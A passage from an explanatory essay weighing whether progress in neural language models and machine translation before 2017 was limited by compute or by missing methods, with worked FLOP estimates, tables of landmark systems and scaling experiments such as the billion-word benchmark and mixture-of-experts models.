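# Was progress in neural language models and machine translation before 2017 limited by compute or by ideas?

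## The question and the models it concerns

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting the next word from the words before it. Machine translation is automatic translation from one human language into another. Neural networks, programs that learn numerical weights from examples, now dominate both fields. Researchers were already trying them on both tasks in the 1990s, but until the 2010s the leading systems relied mainly on counts of words and phrases in large collections of text. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, appeared in 2017.

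The delay has two obvious explanations. Perhaps the networks of the 1990s were roughly right, but computers were too slow to train them at a useful size. Or perhaps the methods were missing, and faster computers would only have produced larger networks that still did not work well. To weigh these explanations, readers need to know what the models were, how researchers scored them, and how people estimate the computing that went into them.

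### Language models

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each conditional on the words before it. An n-gram model estimates those probabilities by counting, and uses only the previous n − 1 words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with a corpus of three sentences, "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". With n = 2, the model needs only counts of adjacent pairs. Two of the three sentences begin with "I", so "I" has probability 2/3 as an opening word. "Am" follows "I" 2/3 of the time, "Sam" follows "am" half the time, and a sentence ends after "Sam" half the time. The model therefore gives "I am Sam" a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/9.

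Perplexity turns such a probability into a score per word, and lower is better. The sentence took four predictions, counting the end of the sentence as one, so its perplexity is the fourth root of 9, about 1.73. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 1.73 equally likely words. Equivalently, perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, where the loss on a word is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The toy score is misleadingly low because the model's counts included that sentence; a proper test uses text that the model was not trained on.

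An n-gram model applied to new text soon reaches a pair of words it never counted. "I like" does not occur in the three sentences, so its probability is zero. Practitioners therefore have to move some probability from common sequences to unseen ones, which is called smoothing. The problem gets worse when the model uses more of the preceding words. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the whole web is too small to give good counts for entire sentences, and in practice n rarely went above five. The method's great advantage was that counting takes very little arithmetic per word, and by 2006 Google had collected five-word sequences from a trillion words of web text.

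A recurrent network replaces the fixed window with a state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. It reads one word at a time and updates the state after each. In the simple version that Jeffrey Elman described in 1990, the new state is hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ), where xₜ represents the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the previous state, U and W are tables of learned weights, and g is a non-linear function. A further layer turns the state into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. In principle, the state can hold information from the first word onwards.

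In practice, a recurrent network tends to lose information from much earlier in the text. Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence "The flights the airline was canceling were full", where a model must retain the plural "flights" past the singular "airline" in order to predict "were". One difficulty is that the same state has to serve the current prediction and also store whatever later predictions will need. The other arises in training, when the network passes an error signal backwards through every time step and multiplies it at each one. Over a long sequence the signal often shrinks to almost nothing, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem.

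In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network designed to address that problem. It keeps a second list of numbers, the context, alongside the ordinary state and controls it with gates. A gate is a set of values between 0 and 1 that multiply other values, leaving them almost unchanged when the gate is near 1 and removing them when it is near 0. In the form now standard, a forget gate clears old items from the context, an add gate chooses which new items enter it, and an output gate selects the part to use for the current prediction. The network learns from data when to open and close each gate.

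### Translation

Like a language model, a neural translation model predicts each word from the words before it, but it also conditions on the source sentence (Stahlberg, 2019, *Neural Machine Translation*).

Statistical machine translation, the dominant approach before about 2015, combined scores from separate components in a weighted sum. One component stored phrase translations with probabilities estimated from counts, another scored changes of word order, and an n-gram language model scored the fluency of the output. Neural machine translation replaces these components with a single network. Its first successful form was the encoder-decoder, in which one recurrent network (the encoder) condenses the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and a second (the decoder) generates the translation from that list. Attention lets the decoder take a new weighted average over all positions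 of the source for each word it produces. The transformer uses attention instead of recurrence and processes all positions of a training text in parallel.

The usual score for translations is BLEU (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002), which measures overlap with human reference translations. Suppose the reference is "The cat is on the mat" and a system outputs "the the the the the the the". Every output word occurs in the reference, so naive precision is 7/7. BLEU counts a word only as often as it occurs in a single reference, here twice, so the precision falls to 2/7. The full score takes the geometric mean of such precisions for sequences of one to four words, then multiplies it by a penalty for brevity. Without the penalty, the output "of the" could score perfectly on the sequences it contains. Against a sixteen-word reference, the penalty for that two-word output is a factor of e⁻⁷,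 or about 0.0009.

BLEU runs from 0 to 1, and later papers usually multiply it by 100. The score depends on the number of reference translations. Papineni and colleagues found that the same human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two. The score also depends on the scoring script. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014), an early encoder-decoder paper from Google, reported 37.0 for the best competing system of that year, whose official score was 35.8. A one-point gap between two papers may therefore not reflect any difference in translation quality.

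### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a dense network, one that uses all its weights on every input, the usual rule is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the learned weights and tokens are words or word pieces, counted again each time the training repeats them. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, use it for transformers. The six has a simple origin. Producing a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Learning from the error then takes about twice as much again, because, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, each layer must compute one gradient for its weights and another for its input, and each costs about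 as much as the prediction did.

The rule needs care with the models of this period. A recurrent network reuses its weights at every time step, so the relevant count is tokens, not sentences. An LSTM then still takes about two FLOP per weight for each prediction. But in an encoder-decoder, no word passes through all the weights, because source words go through the encoder and target words through the decoder. Vocabulary tables also complicate the count. Looking up a word in the input table takes no arithmetic, while the output layer must compute a score for every word in the vocabulary at every step. Kaplan and colleagues leave both out of the parameter count, which matters little for a very large transformer but a great deal for a small network with a vocabulary of 80,000 words.

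When the architecture is unclear, one can work from the hardware instead:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak rate per chip × utilisation,

where utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts it at 30 to 50 per cent for large distributed runs. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* assumed 33 per cent for graphics processors (GPUs) and 17 per cent for ordinary processors.

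The network of Sutskever and colleagues shows how much these estimates can differ. It had 384 million parameters, but only 64 million were in the LSTM layers, split equally between the encoder and decoder. The output layer had another 80 million, and the input tables had the remaining 240 million. The training text contained 304 million English source words and 348 million French target words. Training took 7.5 passes through this text, which lasted about ten days on eight GPUs.

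| Estimate | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Every parameter, every word | 6 × 384M × 652M × 7.5 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Only the weights each word passes through | 6 × (32M × 304M + 112M × 348M) × 7.5 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Hardware, at OpenAI's assumed peak rate and utilisation | 8 × 10 days × 3.5 × 10¹² per second × 0.33 | 8 × 10¹⁸ |

OpenAI counted operations and published an estimate of 7.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, close to its hardware figure. But the factors it listed multiply to 1.1 × 10¹⁹, and they assume that each word uses nearly all the parameters. If the middle row is right, the GPUs ran at about 9 per cent of their peak, not 33 per cent. OpenAI aimed to be within a factor of two or three for results after 2012, and within a factor of ten for older ones. A historical argument that depends on a factor of two in compute is therefore weak.

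### Two counterfactuals

A period was compute-limited if its researchers would have made progress sooner with more compute and the same methods, and ideas-limited if they would have done so with better methods and the same compute.

Under these definitions, compute and ideas can limit progress at the same time. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of a transformer language model falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. From a loss of 4.0, this would lower perplexity from 55 to 35. An innovation that reached any given loss with a tenth of the compute would bring the same improvement. Its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed, would be ten. The exponent describes transformers around 2020, and there is no reason to expect the same number for a recurrent network in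 1995. Because both limits can apply, the useful question is how much sooner progress would have come with a plausible amount of extra compute, and how much sooner with a plausible set of missing methods.

The two quantities may also be inseparable. Some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tests for this by training an LSTM, a transformer without the main improvements made since 2017, and a modern transformer at a range of sizes. If a method helps only in large training runs, a researcher who tried it in 1997 might have seen no benefit and moved on. Methods also determine how much compute can be used to train a single model. According to OpenAI, limits on parallelism in both algorithms and hardware restricted the size of training runs, and adding more GPUs brought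 diminishing returns between 2014 and 2016. People also find methods by running experiments, and they can run fewer of them on slow machines.

A shortage of data is a third possible explanation, competing with both compute and ideas. Kaplan and colleagues get steady gains only when model size and training text grow together, with roughly five times the text for a model eight times as large. Translation is more demanding because it needs sentences paired with their translations. *Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn, 2017) attributes the failure of the neural translation models of 1997 to training sets too small for anything but toy examples, and to computation far beyond the machines of the day. Faster computers would have met the computational demands but still left too little training data.

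The amount of compute a laboratory uses also depends on its willingness to spend. A laboratory that could have bought ten times more computing and did not was limited by conviction or money rather than by the available machines. OpenAI suspects that both the available hardware and the willingness to pay for large experiments set the slow pace before 2012. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending, with better hardware playing a smaller part. In *Deep Learning Takes on Translation* (Communications of the ACM, 2017), Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, attributed the revival of neural networks to fast computers, big data, new ideas and the fact that "People started believing." Such belief is hard to classify as either compute or ideas, because it leads laboratories to buy more compute but usually comes from results, which may owe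 as much to a new method as to a larger machine.

### Timeline, 1990 to 2017

Most of these dates come from the histories by Koehn and Stahlberg and from Jurafsky and Martin.

- 1990: Elman publishes the simple recurrent network.
- 1997: Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduce the LSTM. Forcada and Ñeco, and separately Castaño and colleagues, propose neural translation models that closely resemble those of twenty years later.
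- 2003: Bengio and colleagues publish a neural language model that predicts the next word from a fixed window of earlier ones.
- 2007: Schwenk reports large improvements from adding a neural language model to a statistical translation system.
- 2010: Mikolov and colleagues publish a recurrent language model.
- 2013: Kalchbrenner and Blunsom generate translations from a fixed-length neural representation of the source sentence.
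- 2014: Sutskever and colleagues, and Cho and colleagues, build recurrent encoder-decoders. In September Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio add attention.
- 2015: One purely neural system enters the annual WMT translation competition and loses to statistical systems.
- 2016: Neural systems win WMT in almost every language pair, and Google begins to replace its phrase-based translation service with a neural one.
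- 2017: Almost all WMT entries are neural. In June Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, publish the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*.

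## What was trained, and on what machines, from 1990 to 2017

In the 1990s a few researchers built neural networks that predicted or translated text in ways similar to later systems, but most of this work stalled. Some of the researchers complained at the time about slow computers. Their networks were small enough that one can calculate the training compute by hand.

### A text compressor

A compressor gives short codes to likely characters and long codes to unlikely ones, so a good language model also makes a good compressor. Schmidhuber and Heil, in *Predictive Coding with Neural Nets*, trained a network to predict each character of a German newspaper article from the five characters before it. They presented the work in 1994 and published a journal version in 1996.

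Their alphabet had 80 characters and their network had 430 hidden units, which gives about 207,000 weights. A complete table of counts for the same task would have needed 80⁶ entries, or about 260 billion. The training text was 40 articles of 10,000 to 20,000 characters each, and they trained the network on it for 25 passes. At six operations per weight per character, training took between 1.2 × 10¹³ and 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOP.

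On new articles from the same newspaper, the network compressed the text by a factor of 2.72. Gzip, the best standard program Schmidhuber and Heil tried, compressed it by a factor of 2.29 and ran about a thousand times faster. According to the computer scientist Matthew Mahoney, training took days on an HP 700 workstation, and the method was too slow to test on the usual benchmarks. Schmidhuber and Heil also said they could not run extensive experiments on their computers. They recommended special hardware for neural networks and expected longer windows and recurrent networks to do better.

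The comparison favoured the network, though, because it had already trained on 40 articles from that newspaper, while gzip starts from nothing on every file. On articles from a different newspaper, the network's lead over gzip fell from 19 per cent to 8 per cent. The comparison also omitted a predictor based on counts, which would have been the relevant baseline for a language model.

They also trained the network to minimise squared error, which is a poor match for compression. If the network gives a character a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01 and that character occurs, the squared error rises only from 0.980 to 0.998, but the ideal code grows from 6.6 bits to 10. Training on the logarithm of the probability, as Sutskever and colleagues did in 2014, would have penalised the mistake in proportion to the extra bits and added almost no computation. A different training objective could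 therefore have improved this model even without the better hardware its authors asked for.

### Two translation networks of 1997

In *A connectionist approach to machine translation* (1997), Castano and Casacuberta proposed a recurrent network that translated text directly. They considered earlier neural translators too complex and too dependent on people to prepare the training data. Their follow-up with Vidal, *Machine Translation using Neural Networks and Finite-State Models* (1997), compared the network with finite-state transducers, which translate by moving through a graph of states and emitting words along the way.

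The task was tiny, with sentences that described simple arrangements of circles, squares and triangles and a vocabulary of about 30 words in each language. The networks had between 17,160 and 80,360 weights, and the training sets reported for the two Spanish-to-English tasks ran from 500 to 3,000 sentence pairs. On the harder of these tasks, where sentences could also describe adding or removing shapes, the network trained on 3,000 pairs translated 98.4 per cent of test sentences exactly right, compared with 48.7 per cent for the best transducer. However, training took days or even weeks for the networks and only minutes for the transducers.

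The network did learn to retain earlier words. In one example, the Spanish sentence opens with the verb for "is removed", which comes at the end of the English sentence. The network received a window of 14 Spanish words at each step, and the verb had left that window well before it was needed in English. To translate such a sentence correctly, the network had to carry the verb in its state.

The smallest network needed 1,000 to 3,000 passes through its training data. If the largest needed 3,000 passes through 3,000 sentence pairs, at about 16 words per sentence, training it took roughly 7 × 10¹³ FLOP. This estimate is probably high, but it puts the network's training compute within a factor of ten of the newspaper compressor's.

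Forcada and Ñeco (1997), in *Recursive hetero-associative memories for translation*, came closer to the later encoder-decoder. One part of their system turned the whole input string into a numerical representation, and another produced the output string from it. Earlier researchers had trained a separate memory of this kind for each language and then connected the two. Forcada and Ñeco's system translated directly from one language to the other, which they found easier to train. It learned only simple translation tasks. Forcada (2017), in *Making sense of neural machine translation*, called the modern encoder-decoder "coincidentally similar" to it, which suggests that the 2014 designs were not based on the 1997 one.

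### Did these networks lack computing or methods?

Koehn attributes the failure of the 1997 models to too little data and far too little computing, which is a common explanation. Costa-jussà (2018) gives the same two reasons in *From Feature to Paradigm*, and the bibliography *Neural Network Models* cites a lack of computational resources. In MultiLingual's *Q&A With IAMT Award of Honour Winner Mikel L. Forcada*, Forcada also recalled lacking "the formidable computing power available now". None of these accounts includes a calculation.

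A rough calculation supports Koehn on the size of the gap. The 2014 network of Sutskever and colleagues took about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, some 30,000 times the estimate for the largest network of Castaño and colleagues. If the 1997 run took a week, the same machine would have needed about 600 years for the 2014 one. (Much larger machines existed in 1997, but a university translation group did not have them to itself.)

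There is also direct evidence that computing power held back the 1997 experiments. Castaño and colleagues tried only two sizes of training set on one of their tasks because the networks took so long to train. Data was not the obstacle there, since they generated their sentences semi-automatically. Real parallel text was scarcer, but it existed for some languages. By 1993, IBM's statistical translation group had trained on more than a million sentence pairs from the Canadian parliament. A group that needed days or weeks to train on 3,000 short sentences could not have used a million long ones, so Koehn's point about data seems to be partly a point about compute.

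But the 1997 design probably would not have worked at a larger size. Castaño and colleagues represented each word as a list of zeros with a single 1, and the network learned separate weights for each word in each position of the window. These made up about 57,000 of the largest network's 80,360 weights. With the 160,000-word source vocabulary that Sutskever and colleagues used, there would have been more than 300 million of them. What the network learned about a word in one position also would not have helped it in another.

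Another weakness of the design was that the network began to output English words as soon as it read the first Spanish ones. This suits languages with similar word order, but not those in which the first word of the translation depends on the end of the source sentence. The training procedure also cut off the error signal instead of passing it back through all the earlier time steps, so the network had no direct way to learn that a word would matter much later.

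Ñeco and Forcada faced a related difficulty. Ñeco and colleagues, working on networks that could wait before producing output, pointed out that the network isn't given the correspondence between parts of the input and parts of the output. It has to learn this timing as well, so they proposed a new error function. Attention handled a similar problem much better in 2014.

The remedies Castaño and colleagues proposed were mostly methods: compact word codes, smaller networks, grouping words into categories, and new architectures or training procedures. But they wanted most of these in order to cut training time. They were looking for innovations with a compute-equivalent gain because they could not get the compute.

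Some of those methods took years to arrive. A few researchers kept working on Castaño's network in the 2000s, so Koehn exaggerates slightly when he writes that the field abandoned the idea for almost two decades. These researchers first took compact word codes from a separate network, found that the codes sometimes suited translation badly, and then added a layer that learned them during translation training. Bengio and colleagues had published a language model with learned word codes in 2003.

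The encoder-decoders of 2014 are further evidence against explaining progress by compute alone. Their builders had GPUs and millions of sentence pairs, but most of the networks still failed on long sentences. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014) found that translation quality fell quickly as sentences grew longer, and Koehn himself credits attention with making neural translation competitive. Sutskever and colleagues avoided the problem by feeding in the source sentence backwards, which required no extra compute.

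Koehn is right that nobody in 1997 could have trained a 2014 network on a workstation of the time. But faster workstations would not necessarily have made the 1997 networks useful, though they would probably have let researchers find out sooner what was wrong with those networks.

### The fast-weight network of 1991

If missing methods caused part of the delay, it matters when they first appeared. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), by Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, argues that a network Schmidhuber described in 1991 is equivalent to a simplified transformer.

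The 1991 design uses two networks. A slow network learns its weights in the usual way, and for each input it rewrites the weights of a fast network, which then serves as a short-term memory. In modern notation, the slow network turns each input into a key k, a value v and a query q, all of them lists of numbers. It adds the product of value and key to the fast weights, then reads the memory with the query:

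Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, and yₜ = Wₜqₜ.

Starting from an empty memory and writing out the sum gives

yₜ = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · qₜ), for all i up to t.

The output is a sum of all the values so far, each multiplied by how well its key matches the current query. A transformer's attention uses the same formula, except that it takes the exponential of each match and divides by their sum, so that the multipliers are positive and add up to one.

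The algebra is correct, and researchers did propose the "linear transformers" in the title, as an alternative that needs less computation than the standard kind. But the missing exponential matters. If two keys match a query with scores of 4 and 2, the 1991 rule weights their values two to one. With the exponential, the ratio is about 7.4 to one and grows quickly as the scores move apart, so a transformer can put almost all its weight on a single earlier word. The 1991 memory also has a fixed size. With keys of length d, it can store at most d values without interference between them.

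Beyond what it shared with the 1991 network, the 2017 transformer ran several attention operations side by side in each layer, stacked many layers with connections that skip over them, marked the position of each word, and processed all positions of a training text in parallel. The 1991 network had been tried only on small artificial tasks, so readers could not have told from its results that it was a good way to model language.

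This case can support either side. The core operation was available 26 years before the transformer, and it needed little compute because the work per word does not grow with the length of the text. That counts against the view that nobody could have thought of it. But researchers recognised the connection only after the transformer had succeeded. An equation is only part of a method until someone knows it is worth scaling up, and finding that out takes experiments, which require compute.

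### Landmark systems from 2003 to 2016

The language model that Bengio and colleagues published in 2003 was far larger than anything from the 1990s. They trained it on 14 million words of news, and five passes took about three weeks on 40 processors. Most of the arithmetic went into the output layer, which scored each of about 18,000 words at every step.

That output layer remained an obstacle for a decade. Schwenk's neural language models, first used in translation in 2006 and 2007, mainly re-ranked candidate translations from a statistical system. Costa-jussà describes how this line of work restricted the vocabulary to limit computation. Koehn reports that other groups took up Schwenk's ideas slowly, mostly because of the computing involved, and that many groups lacked either GPUs or the experience to use them. A group with a GPU but no program that ran well on it was short of compute in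 practice. In 2010, Mikolov and colleagues trained their recurrent language model on only 6.4 million words, less than half of what Bengio's group had used, and their most complex networks still took weeks to train.

By 2016, Google was training neural language models and translation systems on dozens of GPUs. For *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Jozefowicz and colleagues trained LSTM language models on about 800 million words, and the largest took around three weeks on 32 GPUs. Google's new translation system was an encoder-decoder with attention and eight LSTM layers. Its basic English-to-French model took about six days to train on 96 GPUs.

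All the FLOP figures below are estimates. The first four come from counting operations, and the two for 2016 come from the hardware rule, assuming utilisation between 10 and 33 per cent.

| System | Parameters | Training text | Hardware and time | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber and Heil, 1994 | 207,000 | 0.4M–0.8M characters, 25 passes | One workstation, days | 1–3 × 10¹³ |
| Castaño and colleagues, 1997 (largest) | 80,360 | 3,000 sentence pairs | Days to weeks | up to 7 × 10¹³ |
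| Bengio and colleagues, 2003 | 12M | 14M words, 5 passes | 40 processors, 3 weeks | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Sutskever and colleagues, 2014 (one network) | 384M | 652M words, 7.5 passes | 8 GPUs, 10 days | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Jozefowicz and colleagues, 2016 | about 1 billion | 800M words, many passes | 32 K40 GPUs, 3 weeks | 2–8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Google translation, 2016 (English to French) | 8-layer LSTMs | 36M sentence pairs | 96 K80 GPUs, 6 days | 4–14 × 10¹⁹ |

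### Why the estimates for 2014 disagree

The network of Sutskever and colleagues is the best case for checking such figures because they also reported its speed. The earlier calculation gave 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP from counting operations and 8 × 10¹⁸ from the hardware, using OpenAI's assumption of 33 per cent utilisation. The reported speed shows which estimate is closer.

Averaged over the training text, each word passed through about 75 million weights, which makes about 450 million operations including the learning step. The eight GPUs processed 6,300 words per second, so together they performed

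6,300 × 4.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP per second.

At OpenAI's assumed peak of 3.5 × 10¹² per GPU, eight GPUs could have reached 28 × 10¹². Utilisation was therefore about 10 per cent. The speed also fits the reported training time: 7.5 passes through 652 million words at 6,300 words per second take nine days, and the paper gives about ten. The lower estimate is thus the better one. (The paper does not name the GPU, so the utilisation depends on OpenAI's guess at the peak rate. The operation count does not.)

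Much of the waste came from splitting the work among GPUs. A single GPU processed 1,700 words per second, about 22 per cent of the assumed peak. At that rate, eight GPUs would have processed 13,600, but they reached less than half of that. Sutskever and colleagues gave each of the four LSTM layers its own GPU and divided the output layer among the other four. The output layer is not used for the English words, which made up nearly half of the text, so those four GPUs sat idle while the encoder ran, unless the program overlapped one batch with the next. The recurrent layers also had to wait for one another at the start and end of each batch.

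Better programming sped up training elsewhere too. Each batch took as long to process as its longest sentence, so grouping sentences of similar length doubled the training speed on the same hardware.

The figure in the table is the training compute for one network, which scored 30.6 BLEU, below the statistical baseline's 33.3. The result that made the paper famous, 34.8, came from averaging the predictions of five networks. Training all five took about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

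### How fast compute grew, and what paid for it

The training compute of these landmark models grew about 500-fold between 2003 and 2014, or 1.8-fold a year. It grew another 20- to 65-fold between 2014 and 2016, or at least fourfold a year.

Compute grew for quite different reasons in the two periods. Bengio's group used 40 processors for three weeks, or 840 processor-days. Sutskever and colleagues used 80 GPU-days. Hardware time fell by a factor of ten while compute rose 500-fold, so each chip did about 5,000 times as much useful work per day. All of the growth came from better chips, above all the switch from ordinary processors to GPUs, and from programs that made better use of them.

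From 2014 to 2016, training compute grew mostly because researchers used more chips. Google's 2016 translation run took 576 GPU-days, about seven times as many as in 2014. Each K80 board had a peak rate about two and a half times the rate OpenAI assumed for the 2014 GPUs, but it carried two processors, each only about a quarter faster than that assumed rate. This agrees with Epoch AI's finding that spending drove most of the growth in training compute after 2010.

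These comparisons are between single systems from different kinds of laboratory. Bengio's group worked at a university, while the three later systems in the table came from Google, so part of the growth reflects who was doing the research. GPU-days are also a rough measure of money, because prices differ between chips and Google may have counted processors instead of boards, which would halve the estimate of its compute. But a correction of that size would not reverse the contrast between the two periods.

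The systems in the table got better as compute grew, but no two rows differ in compute alone, so we can't conclude from the table that compute caused the progress. Between the translation networks of 1997 and 2014, for example, the vocabulary grew from about 30 words to 80,000 or more, and the training set from thousands of sentence pairs to 12 million. The later network also had gates, learned word codes and a separate encoder and decoder.

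Comparing systems from the same year does not solve this. Sutskever and colleagues list 28.5 BLEU for the attention model of Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, and 30.6 on the same test set for their own single network without attention. The two networks also differed in size and vocabulary, so the scores do not isolate the effect of attention or any other difference.

Causation can also run the other way, since good results attract money for compute. Google had far more reason to put 96 GPUs on a translation model in 2016 than in 2013, because the results of 2014 and 2015 had shown such models worked. And the table contains only systems that people remember. A large network that trained for weeks in 2005 and learned nothing useful would be strong evidence against the compute explanation, but researchers tend not to publish such results.

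## Experiments of the period that added compute or data

Before 2018, a few groups kept one method and gave it more text or a larger network. These experiments isolate the effect of scale better than comparisons between landmark systems do. The earliest used far more text than the others and did not use neural networks.

### Two trillion words for an n-gram model

In 2005 Franz Och, who had joined Google the year before, gave a keynote talk at a workshop on translation data. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, describe the talk from the recollections of one of them who was there. Och's results slide was a bar chart of translation accuracy against the number of words in the language model's training text. Google had improved its system simply by expanding that text, up to well over a trillion words, with more than a thousand processor cores to handle them. Each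 doubling added roughly the same number of BLEU points:

BLEU ≈ a + b × log₂(training words),

where a and b are constants for a given system.

Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) published the details in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, by which time they were using two trillion training tokens and up to 300 billion distinct n-grams. To handle that much text, they used a cruder smoothing rule, which they called Stupid Backoff. If a five-word sequence never occurred in training, the rule drops the earliest word, looks up the remaining four and multiplies the result by a constant, without making the scores add up to one. On less text it was clearly worse than Kneser-Ney smoothing, the standard choice, but Brants and colleagues found that the difference in quality shrank as the text grew, and that Stupid Backoff was good enough with enough data. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues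 (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, later measured a perplexity of 87.9 for Stupid Backoff and 67.6 for Kneser-Ney on about 0.8 billion words, although Stupid Backoff needed only about a quarter of the processor time.

Far more English text was available than neural language models of the time had the compute to use. Bengio's group had trained on 14 million words, about 140,000 times fewer than two trillion. At the speed of that run, one pass through two trillion words would have taken the same 40 processors about 1,600 years. The obstacle was the amount of arithmetic per word. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) lists about ten operations per word for a 5-gram model and more than eight million for a small LSTM, not counting its output layer. As late as 2013, *Joint Space Neural Probabilistic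 Language Model for Statistical Machine Translation* reported training a neural language model on 500,000 sentence pairs, and said such small corpora were common because training took so long.

In translation, however, the two trillion words improved only the language model in Google's system, which needs only text in the target language. The system learned its phrase translations from sentence pairs, and Google's experiment did not add any. The encoder-decoders of 2014 learned entirely from sentence pairs, so in that form they could not use a trillion words of untranslated English.

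Saphra and colleagues also argue that translation researchers had ignored improvements in hardware for too long before 2005. After a brief period of catching up, each further gain required doubling the text again, which meant either doubling the hardware or waiting for faster machines. If they are right, statistical translation was delayed partly because nobody had tried the machines that already existed.

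### Larger recurrent networks on a billion words

Chelba and colleagues wanted a public test large enough to matter in practice. Their corpus has 829 million words of news, with duplicate sentences removed, and a vocabulary of 793,471 words. They shuffled the sentences, so earlier ones don't help a model predict later ones. The recurrent networks they trained on it, with 256, 512 and 1,024 units, reached perplexities of 58.3, 54.5 and 51.3. Training the largest took ten days on 24 processors, even after changes to the software and the model had made training 20 to 50 times faster.

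Each network was combined with a second, non-neural model that used sequences of up to nine words, so the networks do not account for all of the improvement over the 5-gram's 67.6. But the second model was the same in all three runs, so the improvement from 58.3 to 51.3 came from the larger networks.

Williams, Prasad and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models*, went further with an even simpler network. It had no gates, and its recurrence was essentially the one Elman described in 1990. They trained six versions on the same benchmark with a GPU, doubling the number of units each time from 128 to 4,096. Perplexity fell at every step, from 60.8 to 42.4, while training time rose from six hours to two weeks. (These scores combine the network's predictions with those of a 5-gram model, which alone scored 66.9, because the network knew only 64,000 words.)

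This experiment is the period's closest test of an old idea with new compute, and the old idea did well. Tony Robinson, who co-wrote the paper, had worked on recurrent networks for speech in the early 1990s, and according to the paper, that work did not spread because of the cost of computing and memory. However, the experiment also used newer training methods, including noise-contrastive estimation, which dates from around 2010 and avoids scoring the whole vocabulary at every training step, and a rule for adjusting the size of each weight update.

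In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues trained LSTMs of different sizes. Their three smallest networks had perplexities of 54.1, 48.2 and 43.7 (lower is better), with the number of LSTM weights doubling each time. A two-layer network with 151 million LSTM weights reached 30.6. The best models were the largest that fitted into a GPU's memory.

The table converts the perplexities into losses, which makes the gains easier to compare.

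| Experiment | What grew | Extra compute | Perplexity | Cut in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelba and colleagues | 256 to 1,024 units | 4 times the processor time | 58.3 to 51.3 | 3% |
| Williams and colleagues | 128 to 4,096 units | 57 times the GPU time | 60.8 to 42.4 | 9% |
| Jozefowicz and colleagues | 2.4M to 151M LSTM weights | About 24 times the arithmetic per word | 54.1 to 30.6 | 14% |

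The figure of 24 is approximate and includes the output layer. Jozefowicz and colleagues cut that layer's training computation about a hundredfold by scoring a sample of 8,192 words instead of the whole vocabulary. The large LSTM also had a second layer and stronger dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting.

Dropout lowered the perplexity of one large LSTM from 37.9 to 32.2, a 4.5 per cent cut in loss. Each doubling of the number of weights in the small LSTMs cut the loss by 2.5 to 3 per cent. Replacing the LSTM with a simple recurrent network of similar size raised perplexity by about five points. So even in an experiment famous for the finding that "size matters", dropout and the LSTM each improved results about as much as doubling the size of the network once or twice.

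Slow training also limited how many experiments people could run. *Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) trained only two networks on the billion-word corpus because each took weeks. Doubling the number of units per layer lowered perplexity by 22.5 points. The paper predicted that still larger networks would do better, but did not train any.

### More parameters without more arithmetic

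A dense network costs more per word as it grows. Shazeer and colleagues avoided this with a mixture of experts. Between two LSTM layers they placed up to thousands of small networks, the experts, and a gating network that picked a few of them for each word. The output is

y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and G(x)ᵢ is the weight that the gating network gives it. Most of those weights are zero, and the program skips the experts concerned.

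"Outrageously Large Neural Networks" (Shazeer et al., 2017) increased the number of experts, or subnetworks, in a language model from 4 to 4,096 but used only four at a time, which kept the arithmetic per word nearly constant. Perplexity on the billion-word benchmark fell from 45.0 to 34.1. The large LSTM of Jozefowicz and colleagues had reached 34.7 after the same ten passes through the text, with 17 times as much arithmetic per word outside the output layer. It used only about eight times as many GPU-hours, because the output layer also took time and the GPUs ran the model with experts less efficiently. Increasing the arithmetic per word 16-fold, with the total number of parameters held at about four billion, lowered perplexity further, from 34.1 to 28.0.

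Is this evidence for compute or for ideas? Mixtures of experts date from 1991, although the early ones combined whole models and did not save arithmetic in this way. According to Shazeer and colleagues, earlier attempts to activate only part of a network had disappointed partly because GPUs are bad at branching and need large batches, and partly because the data sets were too small for the extra capacity to matter. Their own results support the last point. They trained on up to 100 billion words of Google News and compared their models with an ordinary LSTM that used about the same arithmetic per word:

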